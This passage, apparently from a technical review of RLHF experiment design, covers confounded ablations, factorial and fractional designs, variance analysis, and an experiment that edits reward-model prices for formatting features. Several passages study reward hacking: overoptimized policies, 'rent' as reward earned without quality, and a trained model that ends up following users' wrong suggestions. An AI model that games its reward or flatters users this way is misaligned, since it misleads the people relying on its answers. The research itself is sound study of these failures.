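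Removing components cumulatively leaves more unanswered than removing them one at a time. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that has an extra pretraining stage and scores each response against a reference answer. Its ablation first removes the pretraining, then also removes the reference answers, and the policy gets worse at each step. The second step shows that reference answers help a reward model without the pretraining, but the ablation doesn't test how much they help the recommended model, which has it.

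An ablation meant to vary one factor can also change another. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent made the policy noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good prompts. If so, raising the share also lowered the average prompt quality, and the result doesn't show what would happen with more prompts of equal quality.

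### Tuning and baselines

Tuning each condition separately is among the most common confounders. Ivison and colleagues tried values of the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.05 in pilot runs, then used 0.05 with the 13B reward models and 0.0325 with the 70B ones, because only the larger reward models benefited from a weaker penalty. The 0.6-point advantage of the 70B reward model therefore includes a change in β. The gap would have been smaller if both had used 0.05, and at least as large if both had used 0.0325.

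Comparing each reward model at its own best β is the right test for a developer who will retune after switching. The comparison becomes unfair when one side gets more tuning than the other, because each extra setting is another chance at a high score. In papers that introduce a method, this usually favors the new method because its inventors know it best.

The opposite practice, leaving the baseline at one setting, can bias a comparison even more. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested InfoRM, a reward model that compresses its representation of each response to discard features unrelated to people's preferences. The table shows how GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM and with a standard reward model on prompts that test harmlessness, leaving out ties. InfoRM had no KL penalty in either column.

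| Base model | InfoRM against standard reward model, no KL penalty | InfoRM against standard reward model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% wins, 8% losses | 35% wins, 28% losses |
| Mistral 7B | 69% wins, 10% losses | 38% wins, 33% losses |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% wins, 7% losses | 25% wins, 27% losses |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% wins, 6% losses | 30% wins, 38% losses |

Adding a KL penalty to the baseline reduces the other method's large lead to a near-tie, and with Qwen the baseline wins. On prompts that test helpfulness, however, the penalty made the baseline weaker with two of the four base models. The comparison in the second column changes both the reward model and the penalty, so it can't separate their effects. The main results don't include the cleanest test with a penalty, which would apply one to both sides.

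A few months later, InfoRM was itself used as a baseline and not tuned for the task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, proposed a reward model called CausalRM and compared it with InfoRM on math problems, using PPO with three runs each. On the two main benchmarks, policies trained with CausalRM answered 74.0 percent of questions correctly, and those trained with a standard reward model answered 67.8 percent. Policies trained with InfoRM answered only 48.0 percent, far below the starting policy's 66.9 percent. Yang and colleagues kept InfoRM's compression weight at the recommended 0.1, although Miao and colleagues had tested InfoRM mainly on dialogue. The corresponding weights in CausalRM were 0.001.

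Yang and colleagues found that the InfoRM policy often stopped before putting its final answer in the required box, so the grader had nothing to mark. Much of its 20-point deficit may therefore reflect a formatting failure that a different compression weight could have prevented. They credit 4 points of reward model accuracy to CausalRM's separation of relevant from irrelevant features, because a variant without it scored that much lower. But that variant's accuracies match InfoRM's to the decimal on all seven math benchmarks. If the two are the same model, the 4 points also include the effect of a hundredfold change in compression weight.

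A better approach is to run both methods over a range of settings. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new optimizer with PPO by varying the KL coefficient for both and plotting the reward each achieves against its KL distance, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of coefficient.

### Who keeps the score

A comparison of optimizers needs an evaluator other than the reward model used in training. Otherwise the comparison favors whichever method raises that model's score most, even if overoptimization has made its policy the worst.

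In *OR ELSE*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) replaced PPO's clipping with a smoother rule and raised the average reward from 0.195 to 0.500. Both scores were recorded during training and came from the same reward model used to train the two policies. That reward model ranked only 60 to 61 percent of its own training pairs correctly. In an appendix table, Rane and colleagues compare their evaluation with the held-out prompts and independent judges common in larger projects, and conclude that their evidence supports no claims about what people would prefer.

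The evaluations in these studies vary in how independent they are of training. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, but they also report the share of each policy's responses that are outliers in InfoRM's internal representation, and treat a high share as a sign of reward hacking. One of their methods penalizes the policy for distance in that same representation, so it should do well on this measure whether or not the responses improve. The overlap is subtler in Ivison and colleagues' study. Their reward models learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges one of their benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2. As they lowered β, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while math accuracy fell.

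### Seeds, checkpoints and scale

Ivison and colleagues report one result per setting, with no estimate of how much it would vary across repeated runs. Their appendix lists a PPO run that scored 61.7 with the same setup as the run that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. This difference of 0.5 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35, though one pair of runs gives only a rough estimate.

With that much noise, 14 equally good datasets would typically produce scores spread over 1.2 points. The actual spread was 9.5 points, so the choice of preference data does affect the score. In the comparison of eight PPO runs, each average effect would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. The 1.0-point loss from training the reward model on the mixture is clearly larger than the noise, but the 0.4-point gain from a larger reward model can't be clearly distinguished from it. The top score in a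 set of single runs is also usually inflated by luck, whichever method produced it.

Rane and colleagues measured a gain of 0.305 using three seeds. That is better than using one, but three may still be too few, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6.

The choice of checkpoint matters because policies can peak and then decline. Ivison and colleagues trained their best policy for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its score on a test of following precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and its math accuracy peaked at the end of that pass, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising late in training. The best checkpoint therefore depended on the benchmark. Reporting each method's best checkpoint, as RewardBench 2 did, favors unstable methods, while reporting the last one favors stable methods. Miao and colleagues found that policies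 trained with the standard reward model got markedly worse late in training, so InfoRM's lead over them would probably be smaller if each policy were compared at its peak.

Differences in reward scale are an easily overlooked confounder. Under PPO, widely spread scores push the policy harder, which helps while the policy is still improving and hurts once overoptimization begins, so they can bias a comparison of reward models in either direction. Ivison and colleagues did not scale their reward models' scores, though they report that PPO worked well with different ranges. Yang and colleagues normalized the rewards in all their PPO runs, which reduces the problem.

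Reward scale also confounds comparisons between optimizers. Rane and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt for GRPO, so the standardized scores were always +0.71 and −0.71, whether the raw scores differed by 0.01 or by 3. Their PPO runs used the raw scores. Both optimizers had a nominal β of 0.05, but the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward differed. The GRPO runs also had shorter responses and no reward-predicting network. Rane and colleagues warn that their two-by-two layout isn't a controlled factorial experiment.

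| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What remains tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, preference data | Dataset | Starting policy, DPO settings | Prompts, writers, judges and size of dataset |
| Ivison and colleagues, algorithm | DPO or PPO | Starting policy, labeled pairs | Fresh responses, separate reward model, β, passes over the data |
| Ivison and colleagues, reward model | Reward model's size and data, prompts | Starting policy, PPO | β changes with size; score scale; no repeated runs |
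| Hou and colleagues | Optimizer, reward model size, responses per prompt | Starting policy, number of updates | Batch size with responses; reward shrinking with GRPO |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Pretraining, reference answers | Starting policy, preference data | Reference answers tested only without pretraining |
| Miao and colleagues | Reward model, type of penalty | Starting policy, prompts, PPO | Reward model with penalty, when only the baseline has one |
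| Yang and colleagues | Reward model | Starting policy, PPO settings | InfoRM's weight not retuned for math; answer format |
| Rane and colleagues | Update rule, PPO or GRPO | Starting policy, reward model | Response length, reward scale and extra network with PPO or GRPO; training reward as judge |

### What ablations are good for

These studies are still worth doing, partly because testing every combination of choices would take much longer. One PPO run in the main setup of Ivison and colleagues took three days on a large pod of Google's TPU chips. At that rate, testing four two-way choices one at a time takes five runs, or 15 days. Running all 16 combinations once would take 48 days, and running each three times would take nearly five months.

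An ablation also shows whether a change helps in the recipe a developer already uses, which is often what developers want to know. A team that trains Tulu 2 13B on UltraFeedback can use the finding that a 70B reward model takes far more compute and adds little outside math, without knowing how much reward models matter in general. Some confounders are harmless for this purpose. If a larger reward model works best with a smaller β, for example, the team will adopt both.

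Some conclusions also carry over to other recipes. Ivison and colleagues repeated their main steps with an 8B policy built from Llama 3. PPO again beat DPO, by 0.8 points, and a 70B reward model again beat a small one, by 0.9. But the prompts with more math and code, which had lowered the Llama 2 policy's performance by 0.4 points, lowered the Llama 3 policy's by 6.9, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. With a single run for each policy, we can't tell whether one run failed or the effect of the prompts depends heavily on the starting policy.

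## How does a factorial experiment separate the causes?

An ablation measures the effect of a change within one training recipe, and the same change may have a different effect in another. A factorial experiment tests for this by running every combination of the choices under study. Each choice, such as the reward model, is a factor, and its options, such as weak and strong, are its levels. Agricultural researchers had developed the method by the 1930s.

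### Four runs and three effects

In a hypothetical example, a team trains the same starting policy four times, once for each combination of a weak or strong reward model and a tight or loose KL penalty (a large or small β). It then measures how often each trained policy's answers beat those of a fixed opponent.

| | Tight penalty | Loose penalty | Effect of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward model | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
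| Strong reward model | 58% | 66% | +8 points |
| Effect of the stronger reward model | +3 points | +16 points | |

The reward model's main effect is the average of its effects under the two penalties, (3 + 16)/2 = 9.5 points. The main effect of loosening the penalty is (−5 + 8)/2 = 1.5 points. The interaction, which measures how much one factor's effect depends on the other, is half the difference between the reward model's two effects, (16 − 3)/2 = 6.5 points. Using the penalty's two effects gives the same answer, (8 − (−5))/2 = 6.5. Subtracting the interaction from the reward model's main effect gives its effect under a tight penalty, 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 points, and adding it gives the effect under a loose one, 9.5 + 6.5 = 16 points.

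Main effects can mislead when the interaction is this large. The KL penalty's average effect of 1.5 points makes it look unimportant, although loosening it lowers the score by 5 points with the weak reward model and raises it by 8 with the strong one. The better reward model's average effect is 9.5 points, but no policy in the experiment gained that amount.

Changing one factor at a time would have misled the team further. Starting from the first cell, the better reward model alone adds 3 points and the looser penalty alone subtracts 5. The team would therefore expect both changes together to give 55 + 3 − 5 = 53 percent, but they actually give 66. The team would probably have kept the tight penalty, accepted 58 percent and never trained its best policy.

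Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. In the earlier example of bulleted lists, the reward model's effect at a given β depended on the starting policy when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. A change of scale like this can't remove the interaction in the team's win rates, because loosening the penalty lowers the win rate with one reward model and raises it with the other.

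### More factors

A full design with k factors at two levels each has 2^k combinations and yields 2^k − 1 effects. Three factors take eight runs, which give three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction. The three-factor interaction is half the difference between a two-factor interaction at one level of the third factor and the same interaction at the other level.

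A full factorial design for four factors takes 16 runs and an ablation takes only five, but when results are noisy, the full design needs fewer runs to reach the same precision. Each main effect compares the average of eight runs with the average of the other eight. To match that precision by changing one factor at a time, a team would need eight runs of the original recipe and eight of each altered one, or 40 in all, and it would still learn nothing about interactions.

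Ivison and colleagues' eight PPO runs form a full factorial design that crosses the reward model's size, its training data and the PPO prompts. Every interaction calculated from their scores is smaller than 0.2 points, which is within the noise, so the main effects summarize those runs well. But the experiment didn't separately vary the optimizer, β or the starting policy, which are the factors most likely to interact with the reward model. Math and code prompts lowered the score much more with their Llama 3 policy than in the original runs. If that wasn't just one failed run, the interaction between prompts and starting policy is about 3 points, larger than any main effect in those runs.

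A factor can also be a property of the reward model itself, and Wang and colleagues arranged some of their reward-model edits this way.

A design with two levels per factor shows only whether the outcome is higher at one end than the other. If win rates peak at a β between the tight and loose settings, this design will miss the peak.

### Running only some of the combinations

Researchers often save money by running only a fraction of a full design. Suppose the invented team also wants to compare an old and a new base model for its starting policy, but can still afford only four runs. It labels each factor's two levels − and +, and uses the new base model in the runs where the signs of the other two factors multiply to +. Statisticians write this rule as C = AB.

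| Reward model (A) | KL penalty (B) | Base model (C = AB) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (−) | Tight (−) | New (+) | 55% |
| Strong (+) | Tight (−) | Old (−) | 58% |
| Weak (−) | Loose (+) | Old (−) | 50% |
| Strong (+) | Loose (+) | New (+) | 66% |

Suppose the win rates are the same as before. The policies with the new base model average 60.5 percent and those with the old one average 54, an apparent gain of 6.5 points from the new base model. The interaction in the first example was calculated by adding and subtracting the same four numbers in the same way, so these four runs can't distinguish it from the effect of the base model. Effects that can't be distinguished in this way are called aliases.

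If the new base model makes no difference and the reward model and penalty do interact, a strong reward model with a loose penalty will reach 66 percent on the old base model too. If the new base model adds 6.5 points and there is no interaction, the same combination will reach only 59.5 percent. Both explanations fit all four results perfectly, as does an interaction of 10 points combined with a new base model that lowers the result by 3.5. Repeating the same four runs would not show which explanation is right, so the team has to run a combination that it left out.

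The other estimates have the same problem. The 9.5 points for the reward model are now the sum of its main effect and the interaction between the penalty and the base model. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*, from a set of online course notes, gives the general rule that we can estimate an effect only by assuming that all its aliases are zero.

Many RLHF comparisons contain unplanned aliases. Comparing an assistant built entirely from Llama with one built entirely from Gemma aliases the reward model with the starting policy. Ivison and colleagues used a smaller β with larger reward models, which aliases β with reward model size. These aliases are worse than those in the invented team's design, where no main effect was aliased with another.

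### How large a fraction does RLHF need?

Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution, which is written as a Roman numeral. The definitions summarized here come from *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP.

| Resolution | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Separate from each other, but aliased with two-factor interactions | Aliased with main effects | 3 factors in 4 runs |
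| IV | Separate from each other and from two-factor interactions | May be aliased with each other | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | Separate from each other and from two-factor interactions | Separate from each other, but aliased with three-factor interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

Resolution III designs are popular because they fit many factors into few runs, but the SAS software manual *The FACTEX Procedure* warns that they "offer no protection against interactions". It recommends resolution V if the budget allows, and otherwise resolution IV, followed by more runs if an aliased pair of interactions turns out to matter.

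*Fractional Factorial Designs*, a lecture by Rocke (2025), gives an example of a resolution IV design. The experiment, on chemical stability, varied the concentrations of acid, catalyst and monomer, and the temperature, in eight runs. The first three factors formed a full design, and the product of their signs set the fourth, so D = ABC. The main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but the six two-factor interactions are aliased in pairs: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. If A, B, C and D were the reward model, KL penalty, starting model and optimizer, the interaction between reward model and KL penalty would be aliased with the one between starting model and optimizer.

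That is too little for RLHF, where much of what we want to know is how the factors interact. The formula for the optimal policy implies, for example, that a reward model's effect depends on the KL penalty. A study of attribution therefore needs at least resolution V, which for four factors takes all 16 combinations. Five factors also fit into 16 runs if the fifth factor's sign in each run is the product of the other four signs. A team planning 16 runs can therefore add the training prompts as a factor without adding runs.

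Resolution V still relies on three-factor interactions being small. Researchers often assume they are, but there is a specific reason to doubt it in RLHF. Differences in reward scale act like changes in β unless the optimizer cancels them, as GRPO does, so the interaction between reward model and penalty may depend on the optimizer. In the 16-run design for five factors, that three-factor interaction is aliased with the interaction between the starting model and the prompts, and Ivison and colleagues' Llama 3 result is a reason to suspect that this second interaction exists. Normalizing the rewards in every run would remove much of the problem.

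*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers some evidence that a KL penalty and dividing the reward signal by the group's standard deviation offset each other, though it used small models and checkable rewards instead of a reward model. Training with both a strong KL penalty (β = 1) and this division required about as many successful groups of attempts as training with neither. One plausible reason is that the standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is at most about a half, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward signal and counteracts the penalty.

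### What a factorial effect means

So far, an effect has been a calculation on observed results. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define it without reference to any particular results or statistical model. Each experimental unit i has one potential outcome Y_i(z) for every combination of levels z. In RLHF, a unit could be a planned training run, with its random seed, prompt order and hardware. A run with two factors has four potential outcomes:

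Y_i = (Y_i(weak, tight), Y_i(weak, loose), Y_i(strong, tight), Y_i(strong, loose))

A factorial effect is the average of half of these minus the average of the other half. A list of signs, g, specifies which half is which:

τ_i = (g · Y_i) / 2^(k−1)

The list of signs, g, is (−1, −1, +1, +1) for the reward model and (−1, +1, −1, +1) for the penalty. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the signs for the interaction, (+1, −1, −1, +1). With the invented win rates in the same order, 55, 50, 58 and 66, the interaction is (55 − 50 − 58 + 66)/2 = 6.5. The effect for a whole experiment is the average of τ_i, the effect for unit i, over all its units.

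A unit can receive only one combination, so nobody can observe τ_i. Dasgupta and colleagues show that assigning combinations to units at random still gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect. A team should therefore randomize which combinations go to which machines and seeds, so that the runs with a loose KL penalty don't all end up on the newer cluster. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) builds on the same definitions to cover designs that leave out some combinations.

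The definition assumes that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on what other units receive, and that each treatment level has no hidden versions. The second assumption holds for a particular set of reward-model weights, but not for an ill-defined treatment such as "5 points more accuracy".

An average over units can also hide large differences between them. Suppose the strong reward model with a loose penalty gives a 76 percent win rate on half the seeds and 56 percent on the other half. The average is still 66 percent, but a developer who does only one run has an even chance of doing worse than with the tight penalty. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that their framework also covers other summaries, such as the median effect.

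### Dividing up the variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) measures each factor's importance as its share of the variation in results. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each result and the overall average. In the invented example, the average is 57.25 and the total is 134.75. With two factors at two levels and one run per combination, each effect's part of that total is the square of the effect.

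| Source | Effect | Square | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9.5 | 90.25 | 67% |
| KL penalty | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2% |
| Interaction | 6.5 | 42.25 | 31% |

These shares depend on the levels the team chose. If the loose penalty had been only half as far from the tight one, with win rates of 52.5 and 62 percent, the reward model's main effect would have fallen from 9.5 to 6.25 points. But its share of the variance would have risen to 78 percent, because the interaction would have shrunk even more.

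Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) provide a real example from pretraining in *Mix, Don't Tune*. Pretraining at small scale takes little enough compute to run a large grid. They trained a language model with about 150 million parameters on Arabic text 175 times, once for every combination of seven corpus sizes, five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights to limit overfitting. They measured the loss on held-out Arabic text.

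Corpus size accounted for 58.1 percent of the variance, learning rate for 4.4 percent, and the interaction between them for 37.5 percent. Weight decay contributed almost nothing. The interaction came mainly from the lowest learning rate, which left the model badly undertrained on large corpora but did less harm on small ones. The researchers could see this only because they tested all five learning rates at every corpus size.

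The same runs show how much the choice of levels matters. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the best eight to ten of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, corpus size accounted for 94 to 96 percent of the variance. When they kept 15, it accounted for 80 percent. The figures near 95 percent are more relevant to a developer who already knows roughly which learning rates work, and the 58 percent figure is more relevant to one who might choose any value on the grid.

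### Why a share of variance is not a share of credit

Jeha and colleagues add the interaction to corpus size's own share and conclude that data accounts for 96 percent of the variance. But the interaction belongs to both factors. Adding it to the learning rate's share instead would give the learning rate 42 percent, and the two totals would sum to 138 percent because both include the interaction. Splitting it evenly would give 77 percent to corpus size and 23 percent to the learning rate, but nothing in the experiment supports an even split over any other. Likewise, in the invented example, no calculation can determine how much of the extra gain from combining a strong reward model with a loose penalty is due to the reward model.

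A factor's share also includes the effect of anything that changes along with it. Every model in the 175 runs went through its corpus 100 times, so models trained on the largest corpus got 80 times as much training as those trained on the smallest. Part of the 58.1 percent may be due to the longer training.

A factor's share of the variance also doesn't show whether increasing that factor helps or hurts. In *This is SParTA*, Baruah, Mondal and colleagues (2026) trained 30 versions of a neural network that identifies particles from collider data. The network's width accounted for 11 percent of the variance in performance, and the number of particles it compared in pairs accounted for 12.5 percent. Comparing more particles improved the result in all 12 matched pairs of networks, but widening the network from 40 to 60 units made it worse in all 12.

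Missing combinations can make a factor appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Baruah and colleagues also divided up the variance in their networks' parameter counts, whose causes are known exactly. The number of particles compared in pairs adds no parameters, yet the analysis attributed 6.6 percent of the variance to it. The researchers had trained their widest networks only at the higher particle count, so particle count partly stood in for width. Its share disappeared when they used only the part of the grid with no missing combinations. In an RLHF study the true causes are unknown, so a false share like this would be hard to spot.

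### Telling interaction from noise

Four runs are just enough to estimate an average and three effects, so the team can't also estimate the noise from them. If repeated runs in the invented example had a standard deviation of 3 points, each effect would also have a standard error of 3 points, and the interaction of 6.5 would be only about twice its standard error.

Jeha and colleagues ran into this problem with larger models. They varied how often training repeated the Arabic text and filled the rest of the budget with English. In a model with about 380 million parameters, the main effects of repetition, learning rate and weight decay explained roughly 84 percent of the variance. At 1.43 billion parameters, they explained 12 percent, while the three-factor interaction and noise together made up 39 percent. Removing five of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay cut that last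 share to about 4 percent. With only one run per setting, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the original 39 percent was a real interaction and how much was a few runs going wrong by chance.

Repeated measurements help distinguish an interaction from noise, because results that differ within the same combination of factors must differ for some other reason. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a language model's knowledge of a fact depends on the task that requires it. It crossed 230 facts with up to six tasks and worded the request for each fact in ten ways per task. The variation among wordings provided an estimate of the noise, and the interaction between fact and task was distinguishable from it at all 105 training checkpoints.

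The choice of task accounted for 84 percent of the variance early in pretraining but 3 percent in the final model, although the facts and tasks were nearly the same throughout. An RLHF study could also reach different conclusions about the reward model after 100 steps and after 1,000. The ten wordings measure only one kind of noise. They don't show how much the results would change if someone trained the model again. An RLHF study needs repeated training runs to measure that.

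### Many settings and many seeds

Full grids become impractical with many factors or with continuous ones such as β. Functional ANOVA replaces the grid with a prediction. Researchers train models at many different settings, fit a second model that predicts performance from the settings, and divide up the variance of its predictions. Each prediction is a sum of parts:

ŷ(θ) = f₀ + Σ f_j(θ_j) + Σ f_jk(θ_j, θ_k) + …

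Here f₀ is the overall average. Each f_j is the average prediction at one value of setting j, minus f₀. Each f_jk is the average prediction at a pair of values, minus f₀, f_j and f_k. For the strong reward model with a loose penalty, the parts add up to 57.25 + 4.75 + 0.75 + 3.25 = 66. A part's importance is the average of its square over the whole range of settings, divided by the total variance.

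van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied this to 250,195 training runs of three older kinds of classifier on 100 datasets, with a random forest as the predictor. A support vector machine has one setting, gamma, that controls how far each training example's influence reaches, and another, complexity, that controls how closely the classifier fits the examples. With one type of support vector machine, the interaction between gamma and complexity was more important than complexity alone. Anyone who tuned the two separately could therefore have missed the best combination.

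van Rijn and Hutter warn that a setting can receive a large share even if one default value works well almost everywhere, because the method also counts the damage done by bad values that nobody would use. They checked their rankings by running searches with one setting held fixed, averaged over several fixed values, and the most important settings were indeed the costliest to leave untuned. Their method would be expensive for RLHF. They required at least 150 runs per dataset, which at Ivison and colleagues' three days per run would take well over a year. And the results apply only within the tested range. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* also fitted a model to its different recipes, and its predictions worked for settings between the fitted ones but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

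Random seeds need different treatment, because nobody wants to know the effect of seed 7 in particular. A mixed model estimates a separate effect for each level of the factors under study, but treats seeds as a sample from a large population and estimates only how much they vary:

result = average for the chosen levels + seed effect + residual

Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) used such a model in *DECoVaC* to analyze 9,000 training runs of three image classifiers. The runs covered two optimizers, ten seeds and randomly drawn hyperparameters, with ten reruns of each configuration. They treated the hyperparameters as a random sample too.

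| Source of variation | Variance in accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.00179 | 4.2 points |
| Seeds | 0.00003 | 0.6 points |
| Residual | 0.00043 | 2.1 points |

One seed is not enough, even though seeds account for only about 1 percent of these three variances combined. The seed effect covers only what a seed adds or subtracts by the same amount in every configuration. If a seed helps one configuration but not another, that difference adds to the other rows. The residual also includes differences between reruns with the same seed and settings, and its standard deviation of 2.1 points would be large enough to hide many of the reward-model effects in RLHF studies.

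Using the same seeds for every combination, called blocking, makes comparisons more precise because any effect a seed has on all combinations cancels out. Merola (2023), in *Blocked Cross–Validation*, tested this by tuning random forests to tell rocks from mines in sonar readings. Blocked comparisons had smaller standard errors than ordinary repetitions for every number of runs tested. Most of the benefit came from sharing the split between training and test data, while sharing the forest's own random seed made little difference. For RLHF, this suggests also sharing the evaluation prompts and the order of the training prompts. Sharing a seed may help even less than it does for random forests, because two policies trained with different reward models soon write different responses, after which the same random numbers no longer produce matching runs.

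## What happens when only the reward model is changed?

Wang and colleagues used a fractional factorial design to vary the reward model while keeping the rest of training the same. Policies trained with the two most extreme edits to the reward model differed by about three standard deviations in their use of headers. A calculation made before training predicted most of the changes in style, but the lasting effect on quality was much harder to predict.

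### Changing the price of a header

The policy is a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The original reward model was built from the same base model and comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by mostly the same researchers. That study uses "rent", a term from economics, for reward that a policy earns without delivering quality. Rent is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, both in standard deviations. The gold reward is the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The six parent policies had already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model, and their rent was about 0.7.

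A feature's contribution to a response's score is the average drop in the score when the feature is deleted and every other character stays the same. Wang and colleagues changed the contributions of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. The parent models used about 16 headers and bold passages and about 16 list markers per response. They ended 39 percent of responses with a summary and 3 percent with a resource list.

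To change how many points the reward model gives a feature, the researchers retrained it on its original 3,000 preference pairs and about 3,000 new ones. In most of the new pairs, the two responses are identical except that one lacks one of the four features. The labels are soft, meaning that each is a probability. If the original reward model scores the version with headers Δ points higher, the placebo's label is σ(Δ), so the placebo learns to give each feature the same number of points as the original. An edited reward model's label is σ(Δ + δ), where δ is the intended change in points. When Δ = 1, the placebo's label is a 73 percent chance that the version with headers wins. For an edited model, the label is 99 percent with δ = 4 and 5 percent with δ = −4.

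An early version of the placebo showed why the experiment needed one. It included 1,200 pairs that differed by one deleted sentence. After the parent models had trained against it for 50 steps, their responses had grown longer, and 30 to 42 percent of them hit the length limit, even though the placebo wasn't meant to change how much any feature was rewarded. Once the researchers halved the number of those pairs, training against the placebo produced responses about as long as training against the original reward model did.

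The edits were weaker than intended. A shift of 4 points equals about 1.9 standard deviations of reward, but on the parents' responses the reward for headers rose by only 0.60 to 0.74, and the reward for list markers by 0.24 to 0.49. In one edited model, the reward for an ordinary sentence also rose by 0.45, though no label had targeted it. We therefore can't assume that these reward models differ only in the targeted rewards. Wang and colleagues based their forecasts on each retrained model's actual scores, which include such unintended changes.

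### Two ways to forecast the response

Suppose that an edit changes the reward of response y by Δr(y). If training reaches the optimum under both reward models, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the edit multiplies each response's probability by exp(Δr(y)/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Early in training, the multiplier is instead about exp(ηtΔr(y)), where η is the size of each update and t is the number of updates. Both cases have the form

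π_new(y) = π_old(y)·exp(κΔr(y)) / Z

where κ is 1/β at the optimum and about ηt early on. When κΔr is small, exp(κΔr) is close to 1 + κΔr, and Z is close to 1 + κE[Δr]. If f(y) is the amount of some feature in a response, its average therefore changes by

Δs ≈ κ(E[f·Δr] − E[f]·E[Δr]) = κ·Cov(f, Δr)

According to the covariance predictor, a feature becomes more common if changing the reward model raises the reward more for responses that have more of the feature than for other responses to the same prompt. A developer can estimate the covariance between the feature and the change in reward by sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them with both reward models.

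The other predictor starts from Δp, the measured changes in the reward for each feature, and assumes that a response's reward changes by the sum of the changes for its features. Its forecast is Δs ≈ κΣΔp, where Σ is the features' covariance matrix. The two predictors give the same forecast whenever this assumption holds.

It can fail when a policy gives four equally common responses to a prompt and an edit to the reward model increases the penalty for headers, mostly in long responses.

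| Headers | Length | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | 300 tokens | 0 |
| No | 500 tokens | 0 |
| Yes | 300 tokens | +0.2 |
| Yes | 500 tokens | +1.0 |

The reward for using headers rises by 0.6 on average. Multiplying this by the variance of headers, 0.25, gives 0.15. The covariance of headers with Δr is also 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With κ = 0.5, both methods predict that the share of responses with headers will rise from 50 to 57.5 percent.

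The two predictors give different forecasts for length. The covariance of length with Δr is 140 − 400 × 0.3 = 20, so the covariance predictor forecasts an increase of 10 tokens. The price predictor forecasts no change, because headers are equally common in short and long responses. Exactly reweighting the four responses raises the average length by 11 tokens, to 411, and puts the share with headers at 57.9 percent.

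The original reward model does not score formatting features additively either. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than the 0.20 expected if the effects were additive.

The covariance formula approximates the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the identity for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that after any update, the average of a fixed trait changes by exactly the trait's covariance with the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. That ratio is known only after the update, so the identity can explain a change only afterward. The covariance formula replaces the ratio with the change in reward.

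The tests used checkable rewards instead of a reward model. A small Qwen model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems that included a user's suggested answer, and it earned reward only for being correct. When half the suggestions in training were correct, the model in one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The covariances summed over the updates matched what happened, but a single calculation at the start could not have distinguished the three runs, because they all began with the same model.

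### What the policies did

Wang and colleagues first trained each parent for 50 steps against the placebo, then sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and calculated both forecasts. From each of the six resulting checkpoints they ran nine continuations of 200 steps, for 54 runs in all. Every result below is a difference from the placebo run of the same parent.

The table shows changes by steps 160 to 200, averaged over the six parents and measured in standard deviations among responses to the same prompt. The signs show the direction of the change in reward for headers, list markers, summaries and resource lists, in that order, and 0 means no intended change.

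| Edit | Prices | Headers, observed | Headers, covariance forecast | Length, observed | Length, covariance forecast | Length, price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − − − 0 | −1.45 | −0.54 | 1.28 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| 2 | − + − + | −1.72 | −0.82 | 1.54 | 1.17 | −0.19 |
| 3 | + − − + | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| 4 | + − + 0 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 5 | + + − 0 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 2.01 | 1.67 | 0.46 |
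| 6 | + + + + | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 7 | − − + + | Set aside | | | | |
| 8 | − + + 0 | Set aside | | | | |

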